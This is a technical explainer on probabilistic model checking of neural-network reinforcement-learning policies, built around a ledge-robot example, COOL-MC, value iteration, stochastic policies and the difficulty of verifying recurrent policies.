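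The requirement about the past is now a question about reaching a set of states, the pairs whose count is 2. Under "short" and "back", the robot visits the ledge twice only if it lands there, gets back safely and lands there again, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. The policy therefore breaks the rule that the robot must never visit twice, but it would satisfy a bound of 0.05 on the probability of a second visit. Four states and three counts give twelve possible pairs, but the robot can reach only seven if the check stops at the second visit.

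The policy remains memoryless. It chooses "short" at Start whatever the count is, because the monitor is part of the verifier and the network never receives the monitor's state. An engineer can therefore check a new requirement about the past without retraining the network or changing its inputs.

A policy that could see the count might do better. It could go back to Start after its first visit to Ledge and wait there forever. The robot would then never visit Ledge twice, and it would crash with probability 0.02 and reach Goal with probability 0.8. A memoryless robot can rule out a second visit only by never setting off, or by always pushing from Ledge, which raises the crash probability to 0.08.

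The same method works for any safety property whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise, such as the requirement that a taxi refuel between two jobs. It does not work for "never go back more often than you have waited", because checking that property again requires counting without an upper limit.

### Linear temporal logic and automata

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the second visit without an explicit monitor because its path operators nest freely. The formula F (ledge ∧ X F ledge) holds when the robot visits Ledge and later visits it again. A single probability bound on the whole formula gives the requirement P≤0.05(F (ledge ∧ X F ledge)).

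This is not a PCTL formula, because in PCTL each path operator needs its own probability bound. Adding bounds changes what the formula means: P(F (ledge ∧ P≥0.1(X P≥0.1(F ledge)))) gives the probability that the robot enters Ledge when a return from there is sufficiently probable. Under "short" and "back" this is 0.2, the probability of the first visit, because it includes runs in which the robot never returns. The probability of two actual visits is 0.036.

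LTL can also describe behaviour that goes on forever. G F charged means that a robot recharges infinitely often, and F G stable means that a system eventually becomes stable and stays stable. No finite part of a run determines whether such a formula holds, so the monitor has to be an automaton for infinite runs, which accepts or rejects a run according to which of its states it enters infinitely often. The automaton is normally deterministic, meaning that the labels so far determine its current state. Otherwise, pairing it with the chain would leave choices open, and the result would not be a Markov chain. The size of a deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although requirements are usually short.

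Automata can express slightly more than LTL. For example, an automaton with a few states can check that a label holds at every second step, with no condition on the steps between, but no LTL formula can express this property.

PCTL can express some requirements that LTL cannot. Skalse and Abate point out that LTL describes only what happens on a run, while branching-time logics such as CTL can describe what is possible. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, which can be written in PCTL as P≥1(G P>0(F start)).

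On the Markov chain of a fixed policy, this formula has a narrower meaning than the instruction. It requires that the robot always have some chance of returning under that policy. A robot that always pushes from Ledge has no such chance there, even though "back" is available and would usually succeed. Checking whether the robot *could* return requires considering the other actions in the MDP. PCTL* contains both LTL and PCTL, so one formula can combine the two kinds of statement.

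### Could a reward express the same requirement?

Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which says that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this hypothesis a dogma and recommends being open to other languages for stating goals. Work on verification often makes a stronger claim. Gross and Spieker write that rewards are not expressive enough for complex safety requirements that PCTL can state, and Gross gives the taxi's fuel-reserve formula as an example.

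Both papers cite *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton's proposal that maximising one reward could account for all of intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues object that agents have conflicting objectives. They argue that a weighted sum of these objectives can miss some of the best compromises, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority in which safety always comes first. Their argument concerns conflicts between objectives, not the order of events in time, so it only indirectly supports a claim about "until".

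A reward can measure the probability of an until formula. On the ledge, a single undiscounted reward of 1 for entering Goal measures P(¬crash U goal), just as the crash penalty described earlier measures P(F crash). In the taxi example, whether finishing the second job should earn a reward depends on whether the taxi has ever broken its fuel reserve, which a monitor can record in one extra bit. When each state is paired with this bit, the reward again depends only on the current step.

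Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the strongest general reply along these lines. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories and assume four standard axioms of rational choice:

- **Completeness:** any two distributions are comparable, with indifference allowed.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not go round in circles.
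- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under these axioms, histories have a utility u whose expected value reproduces the preferences. The reward for a step t after a history h can then be u(h·t) − u(h), the change in utility. For a safety property, u can be 0 until the run has a bad prefix and −1 from then on, so the reward is a single penalty of −1 at the step where a monitor detects the violation. A fifth axiom determines when the reward can depend on the latest step alone.

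This reply also addresses much of the earlier negative result. Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward exists for some tasks, including "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. If both ways of doing this are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so using the same action in both states is also optimal. Bowling and colleagues show that this task violates the fifth axiom, and they report that adding information to the state resolves the problem. Abel and colleagues had assumed that rewards ignore history, and they left LTL tasks for later work.

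They also tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small random environments. Under nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward. Tasks without a suitable reward are therefore not limited to contrived examples, but a random set of policies has little in common with a typical safety requirement.

The case against rewards is stronger for the probability bound itself. Skalse and Abate study an objective that ranks policies by how many of their expected rewards reach given thresholds, which is close to asking whether a policy meets a probability bound. They prove that no Markov reward produces the same ranking if some policies reach a threshold and others miss it. The ledge example shows why. If the robot chooses "push" at Ledge with some probability and "back" otherwise, its crash probability rises steadily as it pushes more often, and passes 0.05 when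 it pushes about 41% of the time. The verdict switches from pass to fail at that point, but the expected discounted reward changes continuously.

Bowling and colleagues do not dispute this. They show that maximising one reward under a limit on another can violate both independence and continuity. For example, the robot's owner might insist on the crash bound and, among policies that meet it, prefer the one most likely to reach Goal. The owner then prefers waiting to pushing, because pushing crashes with probability 0.08, which exceeds the bound. If each option is mixed half and half with waiting, the mixture with pushing meets the bound, since it crashes with probability 0.04. It also reaches Goal with probability 0.46, so the owner prefers it to waiting all the time. Independence forbids this reversal. Someone who accepts the axioms may see this as a reason to give up hard limits, but a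 regulator who has to approve or reject a controller will probably keep the limit.

A reward can sometimes pick out the right policies even with a hard limit. Skalse and Abate note that for any single deterministic memoryless policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. On the ledge, a penalty of 1 for "push" and 0 for everything else makes a deterministic policy optimal exactly when it meets the crash bound, but designing that reward required knowing which policies pass. Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a reward or determines that none exists, but it also requires the acceptable policies, along with a model of the environment, as input.

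Requirements about what an agent could do raise a similar difficulty. Skalse and Abate prove that each such requirement has an equivalent reward in any one environment, but that in general no single reward works in every environment. They consider listing the states from which the agent can return to be against the spirit of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments. A model checker can compute that list because it has the model. It can also check the crash bound directly, whatever reward was used to train the network.

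## Building and checking the Markov chain that a policy induces

A memoryless policy settles every choice in an MDP, leaving an induced Markov chain. To check the policy, a program builds this chain by running the network on one state after another, and a model checker then calculates the probability that the policy violates the safety property.

If the policy is deterministic, the chain moves from state s to state s′ with probability

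P(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s), s′).

If the policy works from observations, π(O(s)) replaces π(s). In the sepsis model, for example, a state is just an integer, and Gross uses an observation function to turn it into the 47 clinical numbers that the network takes as input. For the ledge robot that chooses "short" at Start and "back" at Ledge, the chain is:

| State | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|
| Start | Goal (0.8), Ledge (0.2) |
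| Ledge | Start (0.9), Crash (0.1) |
| Goal | Goal (1) |
| Crash | Crash (1) |

### Exploring only what the policy reaches

One could build the whole MDP first and then delete the actions that the policy never takes. COOL-MC avoids this by building only the states that the policy can reach. The procedure that Gross gives runs as follows:

1. Begin with an empty chain and the initial state s₀.
2. If the current state is already in the chain, or no longer matters for the formula, do not explore it further.
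3. Otherwise, add the state to the chain and attach its labels.
4. Query the network for its action a in this state.
5. Look up every next state s′ with Tr(s, a, s′) > 0 in the MDP and record the transition with its probability.
6. Go through steps 2 to 5 for each of these next states.
7. When no new state appears, pass the chain and the formula to Storm.

In the ledge example, with the formula F crash, the program first queries the network at Start. The network returns "short", which can lead to Goal or Ledge. At Ledge it returns "back", which can lead to Crash or to Start, a state already in the chain. Goal leads only to itself and reaching Crash satisfies the formula, so the program stops after two real decisions. It never explores the actions "wait" and "push".

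Because of step 2, the size of the model depends on the formula. When Gross used Storm to compute the highest probability of completing two taxi jobs, Storm built 8,560 states. Adding the fuel-reserve requirement reduced this to 6,880, because Storm could also stop at states where the taxi had already violated that requirement. A chain built for one formula may therefore lack states that another formula needs.

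The network's decisions in states it never reaches have no effect on the result. In the same study, two taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the model's states, yet both completed the two jobs with probability 1. Another network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the fuel-reserve requirement with probability 0. Ranking these networks by their share of optimal decisions would have put them in the wrong order.

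A network usually has one output for every action, so it can give its top score to an action that is unavailable in the current state. COOL-MC then takes the first available action in alphabetical order. Suppose the ledge network has outputs for "back", "push", "short" and "wait", and gives "wait" the top score at Ledge, where only "back" and "push" are available. COOL-MC chooses "back". If the modeller had named that action "retreat", COOL-MC would choose "push", and the crash probability would rise from about 0.024 to 0.08. The verdict therefore applies to the network combined with this rule, and the real controller's software has to follow the same rule for the verdict to carry over.

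The exploration ends only if the number of states reachable under the policy is finite. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) warns that an unbounded counter or list may keep it running forever. The Python library used in the tutorial guards against this with an adjustable limit on the number of states. The program must also recognise states it has already visited, and the tutorial leaves the user to ensure that the comparison covers everything relevant. If the comparison left out the taxi's fuel level, the program would treat a full taxi and an empty one as the same state and compute a wrong probability. States that contain real numbers, such as the angle of CartPole's pole, usually require the bounds and estimates described in a later section.

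### Network size and state count

COOL-MC uses the network only to look up actions, so it works with any architecture. The sepsis network has four layers of 512 neurons, and one query takes roughly 800,000 multiplications. The chain has 717 states, so COOL-MC needs at most 717 queries. Doubling the width of every layer would roughly quadruple the multiplications per query, but if the larger network chose the same actions, the chain would be the same.

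The number of states is harder to control, because each new variable in the model can multiply it. Volk and colleagues model a children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, the model has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds of fruit and four pieces of each, has about 22,500.

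How much a policy shrinks the model depends on whether its choices or chance determine where the system goes. When Gross and colleagues presented COOL-MC in 2022, they compared full models with induced chains on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Model | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Build time | Check time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 s | about 0 s |
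| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 5 s | about 0 s |
| James Bond (Atari) | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 s | 0.3 s |
| Collision, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s | failed |

The taxi policy reaches only 3% of the model's states. In the collision model, an agent has to dodge two moving obstacles that the policy cannot control. The chain for the 10 × 10 grid has 10⁶ states, one for each way to place the agent and the two obstacles, so the policy appears to rule out none of them. It still removes three quarters of the transitions, which was enough for Storm to finish, whereas the full MDP exhausted the laptop's memory. On the 12 × 12 grid, the chain was also too large. In the smaller sepsis model, the policy likewise reaches all 717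 states but reduces the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045.

In every case that finished, building the chain took much longer than checking it. More memory would allow only slightly wider grids, because the number of placements grows with the sixth power of the grid's width. Doubling the width multiplies that number by 64.

### Solving for the probability

Suppose the ledge robot chooses "short" and "back", and let x be the probability that it ever crashes from Start and y the same probability from Ledge. Looking one step ahead from each state gives two equations:

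x = 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · y

y = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.2(0.1 + 0.9x), so 0.82x = 0.02 and x = 1/41, or about 0.0244. The probability from Ledge is 5/41, or about 0.122. If the robot pushes instead, it never returns to Start, so y = 0.4 and x = 0.08.

Infinitely many runs end in Crash, but two equations are enough to compute their total probability. A robot that has returned to Start is as likely to crash as one that has just set out, so x can appear on both sides of an equation.

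For a general chain and a set T of bad states, the model checker sets x(s) = 1 for states in T and x(s) = 0 for states from which no path leads to T. For every other state,

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states. An until formula a U b needs only a small change: T contains the states where b holds, and every state where neither a nor b holds gets the value 0.

Solving the equations gives a probability for every state, which helps locate the source of a problem. Gross and colleagues plotted such probabilities as a heat map of Frozen Lake and saw that their agent fell into the water at only one place.

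Nested formulas such as P≤0.05(F P≥0.1(F crash)) also depend on these values. The model checker first evaluates the inner formula at every state and labels the states that satisfy it, then computes the probability of ever reaching a labelled state.

### Why the graph comes first

If the robot always waits, the equation for Start is x = 1 · x, which only requires the crash probability to be the same before and after waiting. Every number between 0 and 1 solves it, though the true crash probability is 0.

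To fix this, the model checker treats the chain as a graph before calculating any values. It follows the transitions backwards from Crash and marks every state that can reach it. Unmarked states get the value 0. If the chain is finite, the remaining equations then have exactly one solution.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the unwanted solutions spurious fixed points and expresses the graph check in terms of distances. A state's distance to the target is the number of steps on the shortest path to it, or infinity if there is no path. In a Markov chain, the distance is infinite exactly when the probability of reaching the target is 0.

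### Value iteration and when to stop

Direct elimination works for two equations but can require a lot of computation for a million. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), the most common method in probabilistic model checkers is value iteration, which improves an initial guess in rounds. Bad states start at 1 and all other states start at 0. In each round, the checker recomputes every state's value from the current values of its next states.

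With "short" and "back", and with Ledge updated before Start in each round, the first round gives y = 0.1 and x = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The second gives y = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118 and x = 0.0236. After the third, x is about 0.0242. The first value of x is the probability of crashing on the first visit to Ledge, the second is the probability of crashing on one of the first two visits, and so on. Each round reduces the remaining error to 18% of its previous size, because 0.18 is the probability of a round trip from Start to Ledge and back.

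If the checker computes all new values from the old ones, k rounds give the probability of a crash within k steps, with no error except rounding. If the requirement has no deadline, the values approach the true probability but may never reach it, so the checker usually stops when no value changes by more than a small threshold, often 10⁻⁶.

Value iteration stops when the change between rounds falls below a threshold, but Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that this threshold has no formal relation to the error in the result. In their example, the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.05. The iteration stops after four rounds at 0.42 because the last change was only 0.02.

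The error can be much larger when a system changes slowly. Suppose that at each step a robot crashes with probability 5 × 10⁻⁸, retires safely with the same probability, and otherwise continues. By symmetry, it eventually crashes with probability 0.5. The first round of value iteration raises the value from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁸. This change is below the threshold of 10⁻⁶, so a checker that measures absolute changes stops there. A checker that measures changes relative to the current value runs for about 950,000 rounds and stops at 0.045. Both would wrongly report that the robot meets a crash limit of 0.05.

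Stopping value iteration early can only underestimate the probability, because its values approach the probability from below. For a lower bound on success, such as P≥0.95(¬crash U goal), the checker may therefore reject a good policy but will not accept a bad one. For an upper bound on crashes, the underestimate makes the policy look safer than it is, so the checker may accept a bad one.

According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody knew a stopping rule with a guarantee until a few years earlier, and all model checkers did without one. Hartmanns and Kaminski say that value iteration still came close enough to the true value in most case studies, but that inaccurate results had by then turned up in benchmarks and real applications as well as in artificial examples. The lack of a guarantee matters when the result is close to the limit or the system takes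 very long to settle, but it makes no difference for the ledge robot, whose crash probability is half the limit.

### Guaranteed bounds

Interval iteration runs a second sequence that starts from 1 and comes down towards the true probability. For the ledge robot, the two sequences give these bounds on the crash probability from Start:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
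| 2 | 0.0236 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.0242 | 0.0301 |

After the second round, the limit of 0.05 still lies between the bounds. After the third, the upper bound is below 0.05, so the checker can stop with a proven verdict. The graph check is essential because, without it, the upper bound for the robot that always waits would stay at 1 forever.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) computes the upper bounds during the iteration instead of starting them at 1. Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration first runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. To test a guess of 0.03 for Start and 0.13 for Ledge, the checker updates both values once. Ledge becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127, and Start becomes 0.2 × 0.127 = 0.0254. Neither value has risen, which proves that both guesses are upper bounds. If the test fails, the method resumes value iteration from below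 with a smaller threshold and guesses again.

Even these methods can give wrong results because computers store most fractions inexactly and rounding introduces errors. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) rounds every lower value down and every upper value up, so the interval must contain the true probability. However, the two sequences may stop converging before they are as close as the user asked. Storm can also compute with exact fractions, which would give 1/41 for the ledge, but Hartmanns and Kaminski note that the extra running time restricts this to smaller models.

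Chatterjee and colleagues list four sources of error in model checkers: programming bugs, algorithms with unnoticed unsoundness, rounding, and faults in external software. They extended Storm to produce a certificate with its answer, a short proof that a separate and much simpler program can check. For an upper bound on the ledge, the numbers 0.03 and 0.13 are such a certificate, since anyone can repeat the update and see that neither rises. A lower bound needs more evidence, because a false one can also pass this kind of check. For the robot that always waits, the false claim that it crashes with probability at least 1 passes because the equation is x = x, which any value satisfies. A certificate for a lower bound therefore also includes each state's distance to Crash, and a positive lower bound is valid only where that distance is finite.

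Chatterjee and colleagues proved these rules in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated the certificate checker from the same formal theory. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) instead proves the calculation correct, including its rounding, and builds the verified code into a model checker called mcsta. It reports that mcsta's earlier interval iteration for expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs. These proofs cover only the second stage and take the chain as given, so a program that built the chain with a wrong action or transition would still get a valid certificate for that incorrect chain.

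### Policies that choose at random

A stochastic policy also induces a Markov chain. The transition probability averages over the actions:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′).

Suppose the ledge robot always chooses "short" at Start, but at Ledge it pushes with probability 0.45 and goes back with probability 0.55. From Ledge it crashes with probability 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.235 and returns to Start with probability 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495. The equation for Start becomes x = 0.2(0.235 + 0.495x), which gives x ≈ 0.0522. This exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the policy fails.

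A checker that considers only the most likely action would use "back" at Ledge, compute 0.0244, which is too low, and pass the policy. If the robot instead pushes with probability 0.55, the checker would compute 0.08, which is too high, since the true value is about 0.058. Its result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound for the policy that samples its actions.

Gross and Spieker introduced this way of checking stochastic network policies in 2024. Their program explores the model as before, but in each state it keeps every action to which the policy gives a positive probability. The averaging formula then turns the resulting smaller MDP into a chain for Storm to check. They trained one network in each of three environments. The networks for Freeway and Avoidance, the game with two moving obstacles, had two layers of 64 neurons, and the network for Crazy Climber had two layers of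 1,024. They then compared the results for the chain that always takes the policy's most likely action, the chain that samples actions from the policy, and the whole MDP without a policy.

| Probability | Likeliest action | Sampled policy | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Freeway: turning back on the road | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 0.07 s) |
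| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: colliding within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

The shortcut fails completely on Crazy Climber. In the other rows it agrees with the sampled policy to the precision given, but an engineer can't tell from the shortcut's result alone whether the two agree.

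The sampled policies reached as many states as the whole MDP in every row, because softmax gives every action a positive probability, so every state reachable in the MDP is also reachable under the policy. The chain still has fewer transitions, since actions that lead to the same next state merge into one, but it loses the reduction in states that made the taxi chain so small. In Avoidance, the chain built from the most likely actions has 625 states, which is the number of ways to place two obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid. This would fit an agent that never leaves its cell. With sampling, the agent's position varies too, which multiplies the count by 25.

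Building the chain for the sampled Crazy Climber policy took most of 1,313 seconds, while Storm handled the whole Crazy Climber model, with the same number of states, in 0.4 seconds. Avoidance took about 85 milliseconds per state and Crazy Climber about 32, even though the layers in Avoidance's network have only a sixteenth as many neurons. Avoidance has about 57 transitions per state and Crazy Climber about 7, so recording transitions probably took longer than running the network.

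### One policy or all policies

A model checker can also compute the highest and lowest probability over all policies. The equations then contain a maximum or minimum over the actions, as in the earlier formula for v(s). On the ledge, the crash probability ranges from 0, for a robot that always waits, to 0.08, for one that always pushes. If the limit were 0.1, every policy would meet it, including policies with memory, and there would be no need to query the network. With a limit of 0.05, some policies meet it and others don't, so the range alone doesn't determine whether the network's policy does.

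In the sepsis model, Gross found that the probability of survival lies between 0.633 and 0.8751 whatever the treatment. The survival probability in the trained network's chain was 0.8751, the maximum, so no policy could do better in that model. Such a range can also show that no policy can meet a requirement. The probability of low blood pressure is at least 0.5274 under every treatment, so training cannot produce a network that keeps it below 0.5.

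The range is quick to compute if the whole MDP fits in memory, but it is often too wide to be useful. All the maxima Gross and Spieker computed were 1.0, including the one for collisions in Avoidance, where the trained policy's figure was 0.84. The chain of a single policy gives a definite answer, but only for that policy, so a retrained network needs a new chain.

COOL-MC can also check a permissive policy, which allows several actions in a state. Gross and colleagues use one for a taxi whose fuel sensor cannot distinguish between 8, 9 and 10 units of fuel. At each of these levels, the policy allows every action the network would choose at any of the three, and Storm computes the best and worst case. A robot that always chooses "short" but may take any action at Ledge has a crash probability between 0.0244 and 0.08. The limit of 0.05 lies within that range, so whether the robot meets it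 depends on what the network does at Ledge.

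## Why recurrent policies are harder to verify

At each step, a recurrent network takes in the current observation and its hidden state, a vector of numbers carried over from the step before. It outputs an action and a new hidden state. The same environment state can therefore lead to different actions at different times, so querying the network once per state is no longer enough. The case for calling such policies harder to verify rests on four premises:

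1. The next step depends on the environment state s and the hidden state h together, so the states of the induced Markov chain have to be pairs (s, h).
2. A program that builds this chain pair by pair finishes only if the policy can reach finitely many pairs.
3. A finite-state controller with N memory nodes has at most |S| · N pairs, so the program always finishes.
4. A hidden state made of real numbers has no such limit, and its values may never repeat.

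Exploring the chain therefore always works for a memoryless policy in a finite model, but may run forever for a recurrent one. This problem applies to one verification method, and how much it matters depends on which other methods are available.

### Memory with finitely many values

Suppose the ledge robot goes back on its first visit to Ledge and pushes on any later one. It needs two memory nodes, 0 before it has left Ledge for the first time and 1 afterwards. The chain on pairs is:

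| Pair | Action | Next pair (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| (Start, 0) | short | (Goal, 0) (0.8), (Ledge, 0) (0.2) |
| (Ledge, 0) | back | (Start, 1) (0.9), (Crash, 1) (0.1) |
| (Start, 1) | short | (Goal, 1) (0.8), (Ledge, 1) (0.2) |
| (Ledge, 1) | push | (Goal, 1) (0.6), (Crash, 1) (0.4) |

The robot crashes on its first visit to Ledge with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and on its second with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0144. The total is 0.0344, which is below the limit of 0.05. The memory doubles the number of possible pairs from four to eight, and the robot can reach seven of them. The model checker solves the same kind of equations as before.

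### Memory that never repeats

Replacing the two nodes with a single real number h makes the policy a very small recurrent network. The robot begins at Start with h = 0. On each arrival at Start or Ledge, h becomes (h + o)/2, where the observation o is 1 at Ledge and 0 at Start. At Ledge, the robot pushes if h is above 0.66 and otherwise goes back.

On the first four visits to Ledge, h is 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and 0.664, so the robot goes back three times and pushes on the fourth visit. If it kept going back, the value on visit k would be (2/3)(1 − 4⁻ᵏ), which rises towards 2/3 without ever repeating. A counter that runs to four reproduces the behaviour exactly. With either kind of memory, the crash probability is

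0.02 × (1 + 0.18 + 0.18²) + 0.18³ × 0.08 ≈ 0.0247.

In this case the exploration ends, because pushing takes the robot to Goal or Crash. The program finds four pairs at Start and four at Ledge, plus the final ones. If the threshold is 0.7 instead of 0.66, the exploration never ends. The robot goes back every time, since h stays below 2/3, and each round trip produces two new pairs. Yet this robot behaves exactly like a memoryless robot that always chooses "short" and "back", and it has the same crash probability of 1/41.

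A recurrent policy can reach infinitely many hidden states and still behave very simply. Two hidden states are interchangeable if they lead to the same actions whatever observations follow. If the reachable hidden states fall into finitely many groups of interchangeable states, the network is equivalent to a finite-state controller with one node per group. Finding these groups is hard because it requires reasoning about infinitely many hidden states at once.

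### Finite precision

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the hidden state of any implemented network can take only finitely many values. For the robot with threshold 0.7, rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stops the value at Ledge from changing after the twelfth visit, so the exploration ends, with 25 pairs at Start and Ledge.

The example is unusually favourable because the rule halves the old value of h at every step, so early observations soon have little effect. A hidden state of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible values, or about 10⁶¹⁶. A policy reaches only a tiny fraction of these, but that can still be far too many to check. If two different observations are possible at each step, there are more than a trillion observation histories after 40 steps, and each may produce a different hidden state. Under a memoryless policy, each of these histories ends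 in one of the model's |S| states.

A result that relies on rounding also depends on the details of the arithmetic. Hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different h, enough to change the action near a threshold.

### How hard the problem is in theory

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied a minimal recurrent network that receives no observations and is repeatedly applied to its own output. Each hidden layer has at most four neurons, all using the ReLU function max(0, x). The problem is to decide whether some starting point in a given region leads to a target region within T steps.

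The difficulty of verifying a recurrent policy depends on whether there is a time limit T and how T is written. If T is written as T strokes, a longer time limit means a longer input, and the problem is NP-complete, which means a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows a fast way to find one. If T is written in binary, a short input can specify exponentially many steps, and the problem is NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. With no time limit, the problem is undecidable.

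The proof builds a network that simulates an arbitrary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine's tape, a string of zeros and ones, has to fit into a single number. Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4, using the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one, an encoding that dates back to Siegelmann and Sontag in 1991. A tape that starts with 0 then becomes a number between 0.25 and 0.5, and a tape that starts with 1 becomes a number between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges matters because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, which cannot jump from one output to another at a single point. Most points in the starting region don't encode a tape, so the network uses one of its four numbers as a flag that is set as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and stays set.

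In an MDP with only one state, a recurrent policy could simulate a program and choose a certain action when the program halts. Deciding whether the policy ever chooses that action is then the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. For a memoryless deterministic policy in the same MDP, querying the policy once gives the answer.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic on numbers of any length, which no deployed controller has. It also concerns the worst case, and training is unlikely to produce a network that simulates a Turing machine. The theorem rules out a verification method that works for every recurrent policy, but it gives little indication of how hard a particular trained policy will be to verify.

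Some of the difficulty arises even without memory. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether some valid input gives a valid output in a single pass through a feed-forward network is NP-hard, even when the network has just one layer. COOL-MC avoids this problem because it only runs the network on particular states rather than reasoning about a whole region of inputs.

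Verifying a memoryless policy can also be undecidable when the environment's state consists of real numbers. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that reachability is undecidable even when the controller is a feed-forward network and the environment only turns the network's output into the next state. The network in the proof has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. The three numbers represent the current line of a program and the values of two counters, which is enough to simulate any computation. The environment's state carries these numbers from one step to the next, so the network needs no memory of its own.

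In finite models too, moving a policy's memory into the model's state adds states, so the claim that memoryless policies are easier to verify compares policies for the same model. But doing so lets the engineer decide how much memory there is, whereas a recurrent network may spread a single bit over 64 real numbers.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

If the requirement has a deadline, a verifier can remove the recurrence by copying the network once per step and feeding the hidden state of each copy into the next. The result is a feed-forward network, which existing tools accept. Akintunde and colleagues proposed this for recurrent controllers in 2019.

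Verifying a recurrent policy by unrolling it takes much longer as the deadline grows. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) reports that unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1) · n nodes, and that the time needed to verify a feed-forward network can grow exponentially with its size. After 24 hours, the unrolling tool had not finished a 180-step query on a small speaker-recognition network.

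A deadline helps much more when verifying memoryless policies than recurrent ones, because each extra step adds only one round of value iteration over the same states.

### Invariants

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. For the robot with threshold 0.7, one invariant is that h is at most 1/3 at Start and at most 2/3 at Ledge. It holds at the beginning, when h is 0. If h is at most 1/3 at Start, it is at most (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3 on arrival at Ledge, and if it is at most 2/3 at Ledge, it is at most 1/3 back at Start. This argument covers infinitely many pairs of state and h, and it shows that h stays below 0.7. The robot therefore never pushes, and the two-equation calculation for "short" and "back" applies to it.

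The same invariant is too weak when the threshold is 0.66, because it allows h to be on either side of the threshold at Ledge. We are left with the range of 0.0244 to 0.08 found earlier for a robot that may take either action there.

Jacoby and colleagues automated the search for invariants. Their introductory example is a network with one memory unit. At each step, the unit's value becomes max(0, old value + input), where the input lies between −3 and 3. To show that the output stays below 16 for five steps, they propose the invariant that the stored value at step t is at most 3(t − 1). This is true at step 1, when the stored value is 0, and each step adds at most 3, so the output at step 5 is at most 15.

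The tool looks for bounds of this form, a constant times t − 1. If it cannot prove a bound, it tries a looser one. If the bound holds but does not imply the requirement, it tries a tighter one. Each attempt is a query about a single copy of the network with the time step as an extra input, so the network hardly grows. The query about 180 steps took 2.5 seconds.

The search is harder when several memory units affect each other, because loosening the bound on one unit can invalidate the proof for another. Jacoby and colleagues ran 2,850 queries on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons, with up to 20 steps, to check whether small changes to the input could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first. The tool proved this impossible in 1,919 cases and reached no conclusion in the other 931. It did worse on longer sequences because its bounds keep growing with time, while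 the actual values usually do not. The networks had only 2, 4 or 8 memory units per recurrent layer and did not control anything, so the success rate does not show how well the tool would work on larger recurrent policies.

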